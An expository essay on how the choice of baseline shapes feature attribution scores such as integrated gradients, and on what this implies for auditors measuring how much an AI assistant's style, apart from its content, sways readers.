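# How the choice of baseline changes feature attribution, and what follows for judging style in AI messages

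## Attribution, baselines and the two parts of an AI message

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The parts might be the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan form, and the output is a number, such as the probability that the photograph shows a boat. Engineers use the scores to find faults in a model, and a doctor or a loan officer might use them to check which parts of the input a prediction depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applies one such method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The method attributed the grade to a few pixels that seemed to be lesions. It also showed that a network for sorting questions by the kind of answer they need wrongly treated the name "charles" as a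 sign of a yes-or-no question.

Every attribution score is a comparison. A driver who blames ice for a crash is comparing the icy road with the same road without ice. The ice-free road could be dry or wet, and the ice gets more of the blame if it is dry. Sundararajan and colleagues use people's habit of assigning blame this way to explain why attribution needs a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever the actual input contains.

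It is hard to say what absence would be in a photograph, because every pixel must have some colour. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-black image as the baseline. For text, they replaced the numbers that encode each word with zeros, although no actual sentence has that encoding. They wanted a baseline that carries no signal of its own and for which the model's output is near zero, and they conceded that an image of random noise also meets this description.

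Write f for the model, x for the input and x′ for the baseline. An attribution method has the property of completeness if its scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Here aᵢ is the score of part i. Suppose a network gives a photograph a boat-probability of 0.9 and gives the baseline 0.1. The scores then add up to 0.8. With a baseline that gets 0.6, they would add up to only 0.3 for the same photograph and network. If the baseline's output is close to zero, the right-hand side is close to f(x), and the scores can be read as shares of the output. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with a chemistry network and found that pairs of bonded atoms supplied 46% of its output for one molecule. Readers who see only that percentage can easily forget that it depends on a baseline.

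Completeness fixes the sum of the feature scores but not how that sum is divided among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with a model that multiplies two numbers, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). It applies integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes) along a straight line from the baseline to the input. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½, because raising either one alone would leave the product at 0. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. The scores sum to 1 in both cases. Sarpong and Commey see no error in either result. They consider baseline dependence a fault only when a researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents a result that depends on it as canonical.

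The right baseline depends on what somebody wants to know. For microscope slides that contain a tumour, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) takes its baseline from patches of tumour-free slides, so the scores highlight what distinguishes diseased tissue from healthy tissue. Weather and climate models have no obvious blank state, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) lists three candidates, each suited to a different aim: the usual weather for the date, a reference forecast and another run of the same forecast. The choice also affects how well an attribution scores on quality tests. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that, on a standard test with 500 photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.16 with an all-zero image as the baseline, 0.27 with an image of average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the input.

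*FRInGe* (2026) surveys methods that average over a weighted set of baselines, called a reference distribution, instead of relying on a single baseline. This makes the scores less sensitive to any one baseline, but somebody still has to choose the set and the weights.

### Content and presentation

A similar problem comes up when someone asks how an AI assistant's message changed a reader's mind. The message has content, c, which is the facts, claims and reasons it gives, and presentation, p, which is how it gives them, including tone, order, length, warmth and layout. Persuasion researchers often divide messages more finely. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) sorts the features that make a text persuasive into content, structure and style. In the two-part division used here, presentation includes both structure and style.

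Let Y(c, p) be the reader's belief after the message, as a percentage. The presentation effect is then

Y(c, p) − Y(c, p₀)

where p₀ is a reference presentation. The second term is the presentation counterfactual: what the reader would have believed had the same content come in the presentation p₀. The formula needs a p₀ for the same reason that a photograph needs a black image or some substitute. No one can read content on its own. A bare list of facts still has an order, a length and a layout. And the formula has the same shape as the right-hand side of completeness, an output in the actual case minus an output in a reference case.

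Researchers who study the causal effects of language have made similar splits. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) divides what a reader perceives in a text into the property under study, such as politeness, and everything else. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, write the reader's response as a function of one attribute of the text and the remaining language. They define the attribute's effect as an average over a chosen distribution of that remaining language, using the same distribution with and without the attribute. The effect can change with the distribution chosen, so their definition also depends on a reference. But they vary the language around the attribute, while the presentation effect keeps the content of one actual message fixed.

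The two parts of a message may not always be separable. *Text-Transport* (2023) notes that optimism in a text nearly always comes with positive emotion, and that the effect of optimism without the emotion may be hard to interpret, so it measures the two together. A message rewritten into a reference presentation could have the same problem and be unlike anything a person would normally read.

The main reason to separate a message's content from its tone is that people usually consider influence through reasons legitimate and influence through tone alone suspect. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe rational persuasion as offering relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, which works only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny. They describe manipulation as bypassing or weakening that scrutiny.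 *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives emotional framing as an example, since it can change a judgment regardless of the argument's merits. Another reason for the separation is to find out which part of a message persuades people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of checkable claims strongly predicted how persuasive a conversation was, which at least suggests that content mattered a good deal there.

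The distinction between content and presentation doesn't match the one between fair and unfair influence, though. A writer can mislead with content by picking only the facts that favour one side. And plenty of influence that gives no new reasons seems harmless, such as graphic warnings about smoking or dressing up for a job interview, both mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) proposed a definition of manipulation by AI systems that covers any case where a person's response benefits the system and comes about because something bypassed the person's rational deliberation. They acknowledged that this might include a story that plays on the emotions. So a large presentation effect is a reason to look harder at a message, but it takes further argument to show that anything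 is wrong with it.

The lack of a neutral presentation also doesn't excuse every choice of presentation. A surgeon must describe an operation by its 90% survival rate or its 10% fatality rate, and a surgeon who gives both must give one first. Some writers conclude that deliberately choosing the more persuasive wording can't be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a passenger in a crowded subway car, who can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose.

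### Risk figures: content or presentation?

Each of the surgeon's two figures implies the other, so the choice between them clearly belongs to presentation. Other figures are harder to classify. Suppose 10% of untreated patients break a hip within three years, and 5% of those who take a drug. A message can report that the drug cuts the risk by 50% (the relative figure) or that it spares 5 in every 100 patients a broken hip (the absolute figure). Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review of 35 studies, uses this example and finds that relative figures persuade more than absolute ones. The difference is sizeable, about two-thirds of a standard deviation, though none of the studies measured what people went on to do.

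Switching from the absolute to the relative figure removes a fact, though the effect looks like one of wording. A reader who knows that a risk fell from 10% to 5% can work out that it fell by 50%, but the 50% alone isn't enough to work out the two risks.

Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested how much that fact matters by showing visitors to the BBC's news site one of two versions of a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version reported a 50% lower risk for people who ate more mushrooms, and the other reported a fall from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. Afterwards, 189 readers who had seen only the 50% figure guessed the underlying risks. Their median guesses were 17 and 9 in 100, close to the reported figures. Individual guesses were typically much less accurate, with median errors of 11 and 6 points,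 compared with zero for readers who had seen the absolute figures and only had to recall them.

The choice of figure could belong to the content, c, or to the presentation, p. If it belongs to content, the rewritten message must keep the "50%", and any influence that figure has on the reader counts as an effect of the content. If it belongs to presentation, the rewritten message may give the absolute risks instead, and the influence of the "50%" becomes part of the presentation effect. Either decision is defensible, and the measured effect depends on it as well as on the later choice of p₀. Attribution researchers face the same problem when they choose a unit of analysis. Sarpong and Commey ask them to state whether a "feature" is a pixel, a word or a group of words, because scores for different units are not comparable.

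### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A reader gives a claim a 40% chance of being true, then raises that to 70% after reading an AI assistant's message about it. Suppose we also knew what the reader would have believed if the same facts had been presented differently. The reader would have given the claim 50% after a bare list of the facts, 58% after cautious, plain prose, and 69% after a message in the average style of current assistants. With four styles drawn at random, the reader would have given it 40%, 55%, 72% and 85%, a mean of 63%.

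Each of these references resembles a baseline from work on images. The bare list is like the black image, because the writer has removed everything they could. Cautious prose is like a blurred copy, which keeps the outline but loses sharpness. The average assistant style corresponds to an averaged image, and the random styles correspond to baselines drawn from a reference distribution.

| Reference presentation p₀ | Similar image baseline | Belief under p₀ | Presentation effect | Share of the 30-point change | Style-driven influence (threshold: 10 points)? |
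|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare list of the facts | Black | 50% | 20 points | 67% | Yes |
| Cautious plain prose | Blurred | 58% | 12 points | 40% | Yes |
| Average style of current assistants | Averaged | 69% | 1 point | 3% | No |
| Four random styles (mean) | Random | 63% | 7 points | 23% | No |

The message, its facts and the reader are the same in every row. Yet presentation accounts for two-thirds of the change of mind in one row and almost none of it in another. What presentation doesn't get goes to the content, which receives 10 points against the bare list and 29 against the average assistant style. (The 30-point total has a reference of its own, the reader's belief before any message arrived.)

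The last column applies a threshold, counting a presentation effect of 10 points or more as style-driven influence. An auditor who compares the message with a bare list or with cautious prose will find such influence. An auditor who compares it with the average assistant style or the random styles won't, even if the two agree on every belief in the table. With a threshold of 5 points, the comparison with the random styles would also show influence, but the comparison with the average assistant style still wouldn't.

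The mean of 7 points for the random styles also covers a wide spread, with the four draws giving effects of 30, 15, −2 and −15 points. An auditor who drew only the first style would attribute the whole change of mind to presentation, while one who drew only the last would conclude that the assistant's style had kept the reader's belief lower than it would otherwise have been.

All this assumes that a reader and a message are enough like a model and an input for the comparison to be useful, which is open to doubt. Anyone can run a model on the same photograph repeatedly, but a reader who has already seen the facts can't read them for the first time again in another style. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attribution scores as causal effects on the world, and a presentation effect is a causal effect on a person. The step from images to messages is therefore an argument by analogy,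 which the following cases will test, starting with the black image.

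## Features that match a black baseline get no credit

With an all-black baseline, integrated gradients gives no credit to any black pixel, even when the photograph shows a black animal. This follows from the method's formula, which Sundararajan and colleagues designed to fix a fault in a simpler method that uses only the gradient at the input.

In a linear model, such as one that prices a flat at a fixed amount per square metre, anyone can multiply a coefficient by the feature's value and read off the contribution. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, but it does have a gradient for each feature at any given input, so multiplying that gradient by the feature's value seems a natural substitute. It fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a model that has a single input:

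f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output of f therefore rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the gradient method gives x no credit, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. This violates what Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity, the requirement that a feature get some credit if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs.

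### Integrated gradients, step by step

Integrated gradients also counts the gradients from before the output levelled off. It starts with a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The point a fraction α of the way along is x′ + α(x − x′). If the baseline is black, the points between the two ends are dimmer copies of the photograph.

The next step is to ask how fast the output changes as α grows. By the chain rule of calculus, each feature contributes its gradient at that point, multiplied by the speed at which the feature itself is moving. On a straight line feature i moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, because it has to cover that distance while α goes from 0 to 1. So the output changes at the rate

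Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Adding up this rate over the whole line gives the total change in the output, f(x) − f(x′). The sum has one term for each feature, and that term is the feature's score:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Completeness follows from the construction, because the scores are the terms of a sum that equals f(x) − f(x′). In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′).

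A feature's score is its change from the baseline multiplied by its average gradient along the way. In the one-variable example, x goes from a baseline of 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of that path and 0 for the second, so it averages ½, and x gets a credit of 2 × ½ = 1. The gradient method gives x no credit because it uses only the gradient at x = 2, which is 0.

But with a baseline of 1 for the same model and input, the distance from the baseline to x is 1, the gradient is 0 all the way, and the credit is 0. This breaks no axiom, because f(1) and f(2) are both 1 and there is no change in the output to attribute. A baseline of 0.5 gives a credit of 0.5. So a baseline on the flat part of the curve brings back the zero that integrated gradients was meant to prevent.

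A score is also zero when the distance from the baseline is zero, however steep the gradient is.

### Killer whales and blood sugar

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) applies integrated gradients with a black baseline to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The network correctly classifies a photograph of a killer whale with high confidence, but the attribution map doesn't highlight the black parts of the animal. A black pixel has the value 0 in both the photograph and the baseline, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0, which makes the pixel's score 0.

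Checking completeness does not reveal this problem, because the scores still add up to the right total, with all the credit going to the remaining pixels. The black skin gets no credit whether or not the network uses it, so someone who looked only at the map could easily conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the network ignores the skin and relies on the white patches or the water.

Any other single-colour baseline has this problem too. An interactive figure in the same article lets readers pick the baseline colour, and pixels of that colour then get no credit, even when they belong to the main object. This is one reason researchers have tried blurred, random and averaged images instead.

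In the article's medical example, a model predicts a patient's risk from health data that include blood sugar, and it has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient has a reading of 0, which would be fatal, and the model reports a high risk. A doctor runs integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline to find out why. Blood sugar gets a score of 0 because the patient's reading equals the baseline's. With a normal reading as the baseline, the difference would no longer be zero, and the method could correctly attribute the high risk to blood sugar.

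### Does black stand for absence?

Sundararajan and colleagues knew that a feature matching the baseline gets no credit, and they intended this. If the baseline carries no signal, as they wanted, a feature that matches it is missing from the input and shouldn't get credit. They also explain why a near-zero output isn't enough to make a good baseline. Someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that the network's score for "elephant" drops to zero. With that photograph as the baseline, the attributions for a photograph of an elephant could contain traces of the altered microscope.

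I think this defence has to be split in two, because it holds for whole images and fails for single pixels.

A black image contains no whale, so as a whole it does represent the absence of objects. But the formula compares images pixel by pixel, and a black pixel on a killer whale's back doesn't represent absence, because it is part of what makes the animal look like a killer whale. In the blood-sugar case, even the baseline as a whole doesn't represent absence, since a blood sugar of 0 describes a dying patient rather than an unmeasured one.

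A black image does not always produce a near-zero output either. In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) gave one to a network that draws boxes around objects and scores what each box contains, and the network still produced boxes and class scores. They think the near-zero rule seemed to work for image classifiers mainly because a classifier's last step converts its scores into probabilities, which pushes most of them towards zero. They drop the rule and allow any image as a baseline, as long as the attribution scores are read as explaining the difference from that image.

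They still keep black as their default because, they argue, both people and models understand a picture through its pixel values, for which the implicit baseline is 0. This is the weakest part of their case, because assigning 0 to black is only a convention. If a network received its photographs as negatives, 0 would mean white, and an all-zero baseline would hide the whale's white patches instead of its black skin.

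*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example of this, using a linear model that takes a person's height, weight and gender. Against an all-zero baseline, being male gets a credit of 0 if male is coded as 0, and −10 if it is coded as 1, even though the person is the same and both versions of the model always give the same output. The paper's attribution method differs from integrated gradients, but for a linear model both score each feature as its coefficient times its difference from the baseline.

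### The zero baseline in 2026

Zero is still a common default baseline, but recent work seldom assumes without argument that it is neutral. Sarpong and Commey call it "often pathological". *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes it as standard practice that often introduces artifacts or misses relevant features when the baseline is far from any real data. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from brain recordings, equates zero with complete signal absence, but also uses a noise baseline to check whether the explanations are stable.

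A flat line can be a poor baseline for heart recordings. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, point out that no physiological condition makes every sample of an electrocardiogram zero. Cardiologists compare a recording with the patient's heart at rest, so Getnet and colleagues use a resting recording as the baseline. But the two recordings may start at different moments of the heartbeat, and the mismatch produces scores that have nothing to do with the heart's condition. They therefore shift the resting recording until it lines up with the one they want to explain.

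The problem is especially clear for data that consist mostly of zeros. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, study a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal state into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Theirs has 32,768 features, and about 87% of the values are zero. Against a zero baseline, every inactive feature would automatically get a score of 0. They replaced the zeros with each feature's mean over 100 training examples, so that a feature which is usually active can get credit for being silent. (They give this reason for a simpler method that uses the gradient at a single point, but integrated gradients contains the same factor, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.)

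But absences were still hard to find with the new baseline. Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences by adding a clause that expressed a sentiment or deleting the one word that did. They measured how well the scores picked out the features whose activity had changed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Integrated gradients reached 0.792 for additions and only 0.509 for deletions. Their explanation is that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. If so, a better baseline is needed to give absences credit, but it isn't enough on its own.

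A mean baseline has drawbacks too. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* cautions that an average state of the atmosphere may never occur, which could be a problem for a model trained only on states that do. The right baseline depends on the question, so black is still a legitimate choice for finding out what the light parts of a photograph contributed, but the wrong one for finding out whether the network used the whale's black skin.

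### Traits that a message shares with its reference

The same blind spot appears when someone measures a message's presentation effect. Suppose an assistant's message is assured, friendly and neatly laid out, and the reference presentation is the average style of current assistants, which shares those traits. The comparison can't show what the traits do on their own, because both sides have them.

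In the running example, style got 1 point against the average assistant style and 20 points against the bare list of facts. The 20 points consist of two parts:

70 − 50 = (70 − 69) + (69 − 50) = 1 + 19

The 19 points are the influence of the style that assistants share. An auditor who uses the average assistant as the reference will never see this influence, however large it is. If every company made its assistant sound more assured, the reference would become more assured too, and each assistant could still get about 1 point.

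The average style is still a suitable reference for a customer who wants to know whether one assistant relies on style more than its competitors do, but a regulator can't use it to learn how much assistants in general sway people through style.

Like the blood-sugar baseline of 0, a plain reference also misses the effect of some features, including traits that look like the absence of style but can still influence a reader. Suppose someone describes a worrying symptom and gets a two-line reply, whose brevity suggests that there is nothing to worry about. If the reference is a bare list of the same length, the brevity gets no credit for the reassurance, because both texts are equally short.

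The match between pixels and traits isn't exact. A pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of 0, but the presentation effect is a single number for the whole presentation, and a shared trait can still change it by strengthening or weakening the effects of the traits that differ. For example, if friendliness made long messages more persuasive but not short ones, shared friendliness would raise the measured effect of length.

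### When more assurance adds nothing

A presentation effect near zero can also come from saturation, the levelling-off in the ReLU example. Let x now measure how assured a message sounds, with 0 for a plain tone, 1 for an assistant's ordinary assured tone and 2 for a very assured one. Suppose that going from 0 to 1 raises a reader's belief by 15 points and going from 1 to 2 adds nothing. These numbers are invented, and experiments would have to test whether readers respond this way. On these assumptions, the very assured message has a presentation effect of 15 points against the plain tone and 0 against the ordinary assured tone, just as x = 2 got a credit of 1 with a baseline of 0 and no credit with a baseline of 1.

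So a result of 0 has at least two possible explanations. The message may have the same tone as the reference, or a different tone that has no further effect on the reader. In either case, tone could still have an influence, and comparing the message with a plainer reference would help to find out whether it does.

A company could make the same mistake as the gradient method when it tests its assistant's tone. If the assistant already sounds very assured, and the company tests versions that sound slightly more or less so, it will find that readers believe all of them equally. It might conclude that tone doesn't matter, when it only tested a range where small changes in tone have no effect.

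### No blank text and no blank style

The analogy is limited because an all-black photograph could exist, whereas no actual text has the all-zero encoding. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the all-zero baseline on mathematical grounds, because training tends to give unimportant words encodings close to zero, so zero would represent complete unimportance.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that an all-zero encoding could happen to lie very close to a word with a specific meaning. Enguehard prefers the mask token, a placeholder that some language models are given in place of hidden words during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build a model around this idea. It is trained to fill in masked words, so it learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position", and they use the mask as the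 baseline for integrated gradients. They argue that models trained only to predict the next word have no equivalent input, because nothing in their training teaches them to treat zeros or padding (filler that makes texts equally long) as an absence of information.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also substitutes a mask token, and treats it as a clean baseline for text in general. If Madsen and colleagues are right, the token is a clean baseline only for models that learned what it means. But an unnatural baseline doesn't always change the conclusion. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tests attribution methods by replacing words with zeros, then repeats the tests with padding. Its own methods came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

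Messages have no equivalent of the mask, because no one has trained readers to treat one particular style as no style. People may get so used to a standard format, such as the label on a medicine box, that they stop noticing it, but the label still puts some facts first and prints some of them larger. Even a plain or familiar reference presentation therefore has a style.

### No path between two messages

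Integrated gradients also needs a continuous line from the baseline to the input. This works for photographs, which are still photographs when dimmed, but a point halfway between the encodings of two words usually isn't a word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaced the straight line with a path that stays close to actual words. With the padding token as the baseline, this method got better results than ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. When Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline, the ranking reversed, and ordinary integrated gradients did better almost everywhere.

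The integral requires a continuous line between the baseline and the input, and two whole messages have no such line between them. No message is exactly 37% of the way from a bare list to a friendly letter, and nobody can compute a gradient for a reader's belief. A researcher could instead rewrite the message in steps, changing one trait at a time, but then the credit for each trait depends on the order of the steps.

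Suppose the bare list leaves the reader at 50%, adding only an assured tone leaves them at 52%, adding only length leaves them at 53%, and adding both leaves them at 70%. If the researcher changes the tone first, tone gets 2 points and length gets 18. If the researcher changes the length first, length gets 3 points and tone gets 17. Sarpong and Commey describe the same dependence for integrated gradients, where the two endpoints fix the total but its division among the features varies with the path. Sundararajan and colleagues can defend the straight line as the only path that always gives equal credit to features with identical roles and values, but there is no straight line between two messages.

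The total is 20 points in either order because it depends only on the reader's beliefs after the actual message and after the reference. The difference between them, Y(c, p) − Y(c, p₀), is the part of integrated gradients that carries over to messages. It gives one number for the whole presentation, so an auditor who wants to know how much is due to tone has to make further comparisons and justify their order.

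## Blurred, random and averaged images

A single-colour baseline hides pixels of that colour, so researchers have looked for baselines with more than one colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compared several and treated each as an assumption about what a pixel looks like when its information is missing. It did not identify a best baseline. Researchers have since added more, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) used eleven, including some that shuffle a photograph's pixels.

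### What a missing pixel looks like

The maximum-distance baseline replaces each pixel with the valid value furthest from it. In a black-and-white photograph, with 0 for black and 1 for white, a pixel of 0.1 becomes 1 and a pixel of 0.8 becomes 0. No pixel can match its replacement, so the killer whale's black skin can now get credit. The distance is never less than 0.5 and is largest for nearly black or nearly white pixels, so this baseline favours them over mid-grey ones. But dark areas turn white and light areas turn black, which produces a harsh negative of the photograph. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, criticises this baseline because the outlines of objects remain visible. The 2020 article similarly argues that a baseline with so much of the photograph in it doesn't represent missing information.

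Blurring an image removes information in a way that people easily recognise. Each pixel becomes a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, so a missing pixel looks like its surroundings. If the blur averages each pixel equally with the ones next to it, a row with the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, 1. Only the two pixels at the border change, so only they can get credit. A blurred baseline therefore gives more credit to fine detail, such as edges and texture, than to large smooth areas. On the killer whale, the border between black and white skin would get credit, but little of the black skin further away would, unless the blur was very wide.

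Uniform noise gives each pixel a random value, with all values equally likely. This requires no assumption about a missing pixel's colour or surroundings. But in any one random image, some pixels will happen to be close in value to the same pixels in the photograph. Those pixels get almost no credit, which leaves random specks in the attribution map.

A Gaussian noise baseline shifts each pixel of the photograph by a random amount, so it treats a missing pixel as one whose value we know only roughly. If the shifts are small, the baseline stays close to the photograph, and the scores favour pixels where a small change affects the output and can miss features whose effect has already levelled off. As the shifts get larger, the baseline approaches uniform noise.

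Both kinds of noise treat pixels as independent, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours. A baseline drawn from the training data keeps these patterns because it is another real photograph. A missing pixel takes the colour at the same position in that photograph, and pixels with an unusual colour for their position are most likely to gain credit. However, a single draw is a strange reference because it may show an unrelated object, such as a teapot when the input shows a killer whale.

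### Averaging over many baselines

With random baselines, the obvious remedy is to draw many of them and average the scores. Expected gradients does this for a reference distribution D:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ], with x′ drawn from D and α drawn uniformly from 0 to 1

E stands for the average over all draws. For each draw, a computer picks a baseline x′ and a random point on the line from x′ to the photograph, then multiplies each pixel's gradient at that point by the pixel's difference from the baseline. It repeats this and takes the mean. The 2020 article used 500 draws. Completeness now means that the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over D, although they need more draws to converge to that total than integrated gradients needs with one baseline.

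Averaging removes the random specks, but somebody still has to choose D, so it may only postpone the problem, a concern raised in the article. The concern seems partly justified, judging by a linear model, where a pixel's average score is proportional to its difference from the average baseline. Uniform noise averages to mid-grey, so a mid-grey pixel gets 0, as it would with a plain grey baseline. Gaussian noise averages to the photograph itself, so every pixel gets 0 (ignoring the limits on valid values). A deep network isn't linear, so the zeros won't be exact, but a reference distribution can still have blind spots.

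Averaging over real photographs seems to help with the black-baseline problem. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained a classifier of small photographs against a black image and against 1,000 random training photographs. Dark pixels got little credit with the black image, even though they were common, and a large share with the training photographs. Chen and colleagues call the averaged result more sensible, but they judged this by eye, since nobody knows how much credit the dark pixels deserved.

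### An averaged image and an average of attributions

Averaging the training photographs first and using the result as a single baseline would be quicker. For a linear model this gives the same scores, because each score is a coefficient times the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value, and averaging those differences over the photographs is the same as subtracting the average photograph.

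For other models the two procedures can give different results. An example is the earlier model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Its features got 0 and 1 against the baseline (1, 0), so by symmetry they get 1 and 0 against (0, 1). The averaged attributions are ½ for each feature, for a total of 1. But the average of the two baselines is (½, ½), where the output is ¼, although it is 0 at both original baselines. Against this averaged baseline each feature gets ⅜, for a total of ¾.

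Chen and colleagues argue for averaging the attributions from different baselines. They aim to compute the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each feature with its average contribution over all orders of adding features. They prove that the Shapley value for a group of baselines, with missing features filled in from the group, is the average of the values for each baseline separately. An earlier version of their method used the average input as the baseline instead. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average image for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, is a uniform grey, so it also brings back the single-colour problem.

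### Later comparisons

The 2020 article judged its baselines partly by looking at attribution maps for four photographs, without a particular question that could favour one distribution over another. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a network on simulated particle collisions to separate a signal (collisions that produce a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks) from ten kinds of ordinary background collision. They did have a particular question, which was what distinguishes signal from background. A baseline of zeros can't represent the background, because some measurements are never zero, and a rotation angle of zero is just one of the possible angles.

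One study of particle collisions used about 20 collisions of each background kind as baselines, 200 in all, and averaged the attributions over them for 5,000 signal collisions. It then retrained the network using only the highest-scoring features. Features chosen with the background baselines gave better accuracy than those chosen with a baseline of zeros, until the list reached about 15 features. This is good evidence that the background baselines find features useful for the task. It is weaker evidence about which features the original network used, since that network may have relied on less useful ones.

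When every kind of background was weighted equally, the masses of jets (sprays of particles) ranked among the top five features, although they barely separate signal from background. They ranked much lower when each kind was weighted by its frequency, and this weighting also did slightly better after retraining.

The baseline seemed to matter less in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, the 2026 study of depression detection. The study used data from 140 people, half of them with depression, and ranked 19 electrodes by their average scores. Its methods section describes a baseline of zeros and one of Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the training data. The study reports that the rankings agreed well under different baselines, but its results section calls the alternative to zeros "subject-specific local baselines", which leaves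 some doubt about which baselines it compared.

If the alternative was Gaussian noise, the agreement isn't very surprising. The researchers rescaled each electrode's signal to average zero over the training data. If they set the baseline to zero after that step, as is usual, the flat line was the average signal, and the noise varied around that average. The study also averaged the sizes of the scores over time and people before ranking the electrodes, which could smooth out differences between baselines. The result is reassuring about the broad ranking of electrodes, but not about the explanation for any one patient.

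The attribution method also affects how much the baseline matters and which baseline works best, even on the same photographs and the same test. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* changes the path so that an image's broad structure appears before its fine detail. Ordinary integrated gradients scored worst with a black baseline of zeros (0.16) and best with a blurred copy (0.30). The new method scored best with zeros (0.35) and worst with the blurred copy (0.31).

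*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) drops the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. At each step along the path, its method divides the change in the output among the pixels, giving more to those with steeper gradients. A black pixel can therefore get credit even against a black baseline, which the paper still uses as standard practice. But the formula gives every pixel a positive weight, so even a pixel that the network ignores gets a small share of each change.

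### Defining the reference by the model's prediction

Black, blurred and noisy images look uninformative to people but may not be neutral inputs for a network. Tan gives the example of a network that sorts black images from white ones, for which a black image is far from neutral. Tan therefore searches for the input that makes the network's prediction as evenly spread over the classes as possible.

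*FRInGe* (2026) uses the even prediction itself as the reference. With 1,000 classes, that means a probability of 0.1% for each. The method changes the photograph step by step to move the network's prediction towards this even spread. The final image serves as the baseline, and the scores explain the difference between the photograph and that image. Cui and Fan consider it almost impossible to work back from a desired output to an input, and *FRInGe* partly supports their view, since its final image may not quite produce the even prediction. An even prediction also doesn't guarantee an image free of objects. The altered microscope photograph that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about had a near-zero score for "elephant" but still showed a microscope.

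*FRInGe* was compared with ten other methods on six networks. On a test of whether the sizes of the scores match changes in the network's confidence, it had the best average for five of the six networks. On tests that depend mainly on the order of the scores, a method based on progressively blurred images did best, perhaps because the tests also blurred pixels. *FRInGe* still involves a choice of reference, because it allows for other target predictions, such as a tie between two classes, which would answer a different question.

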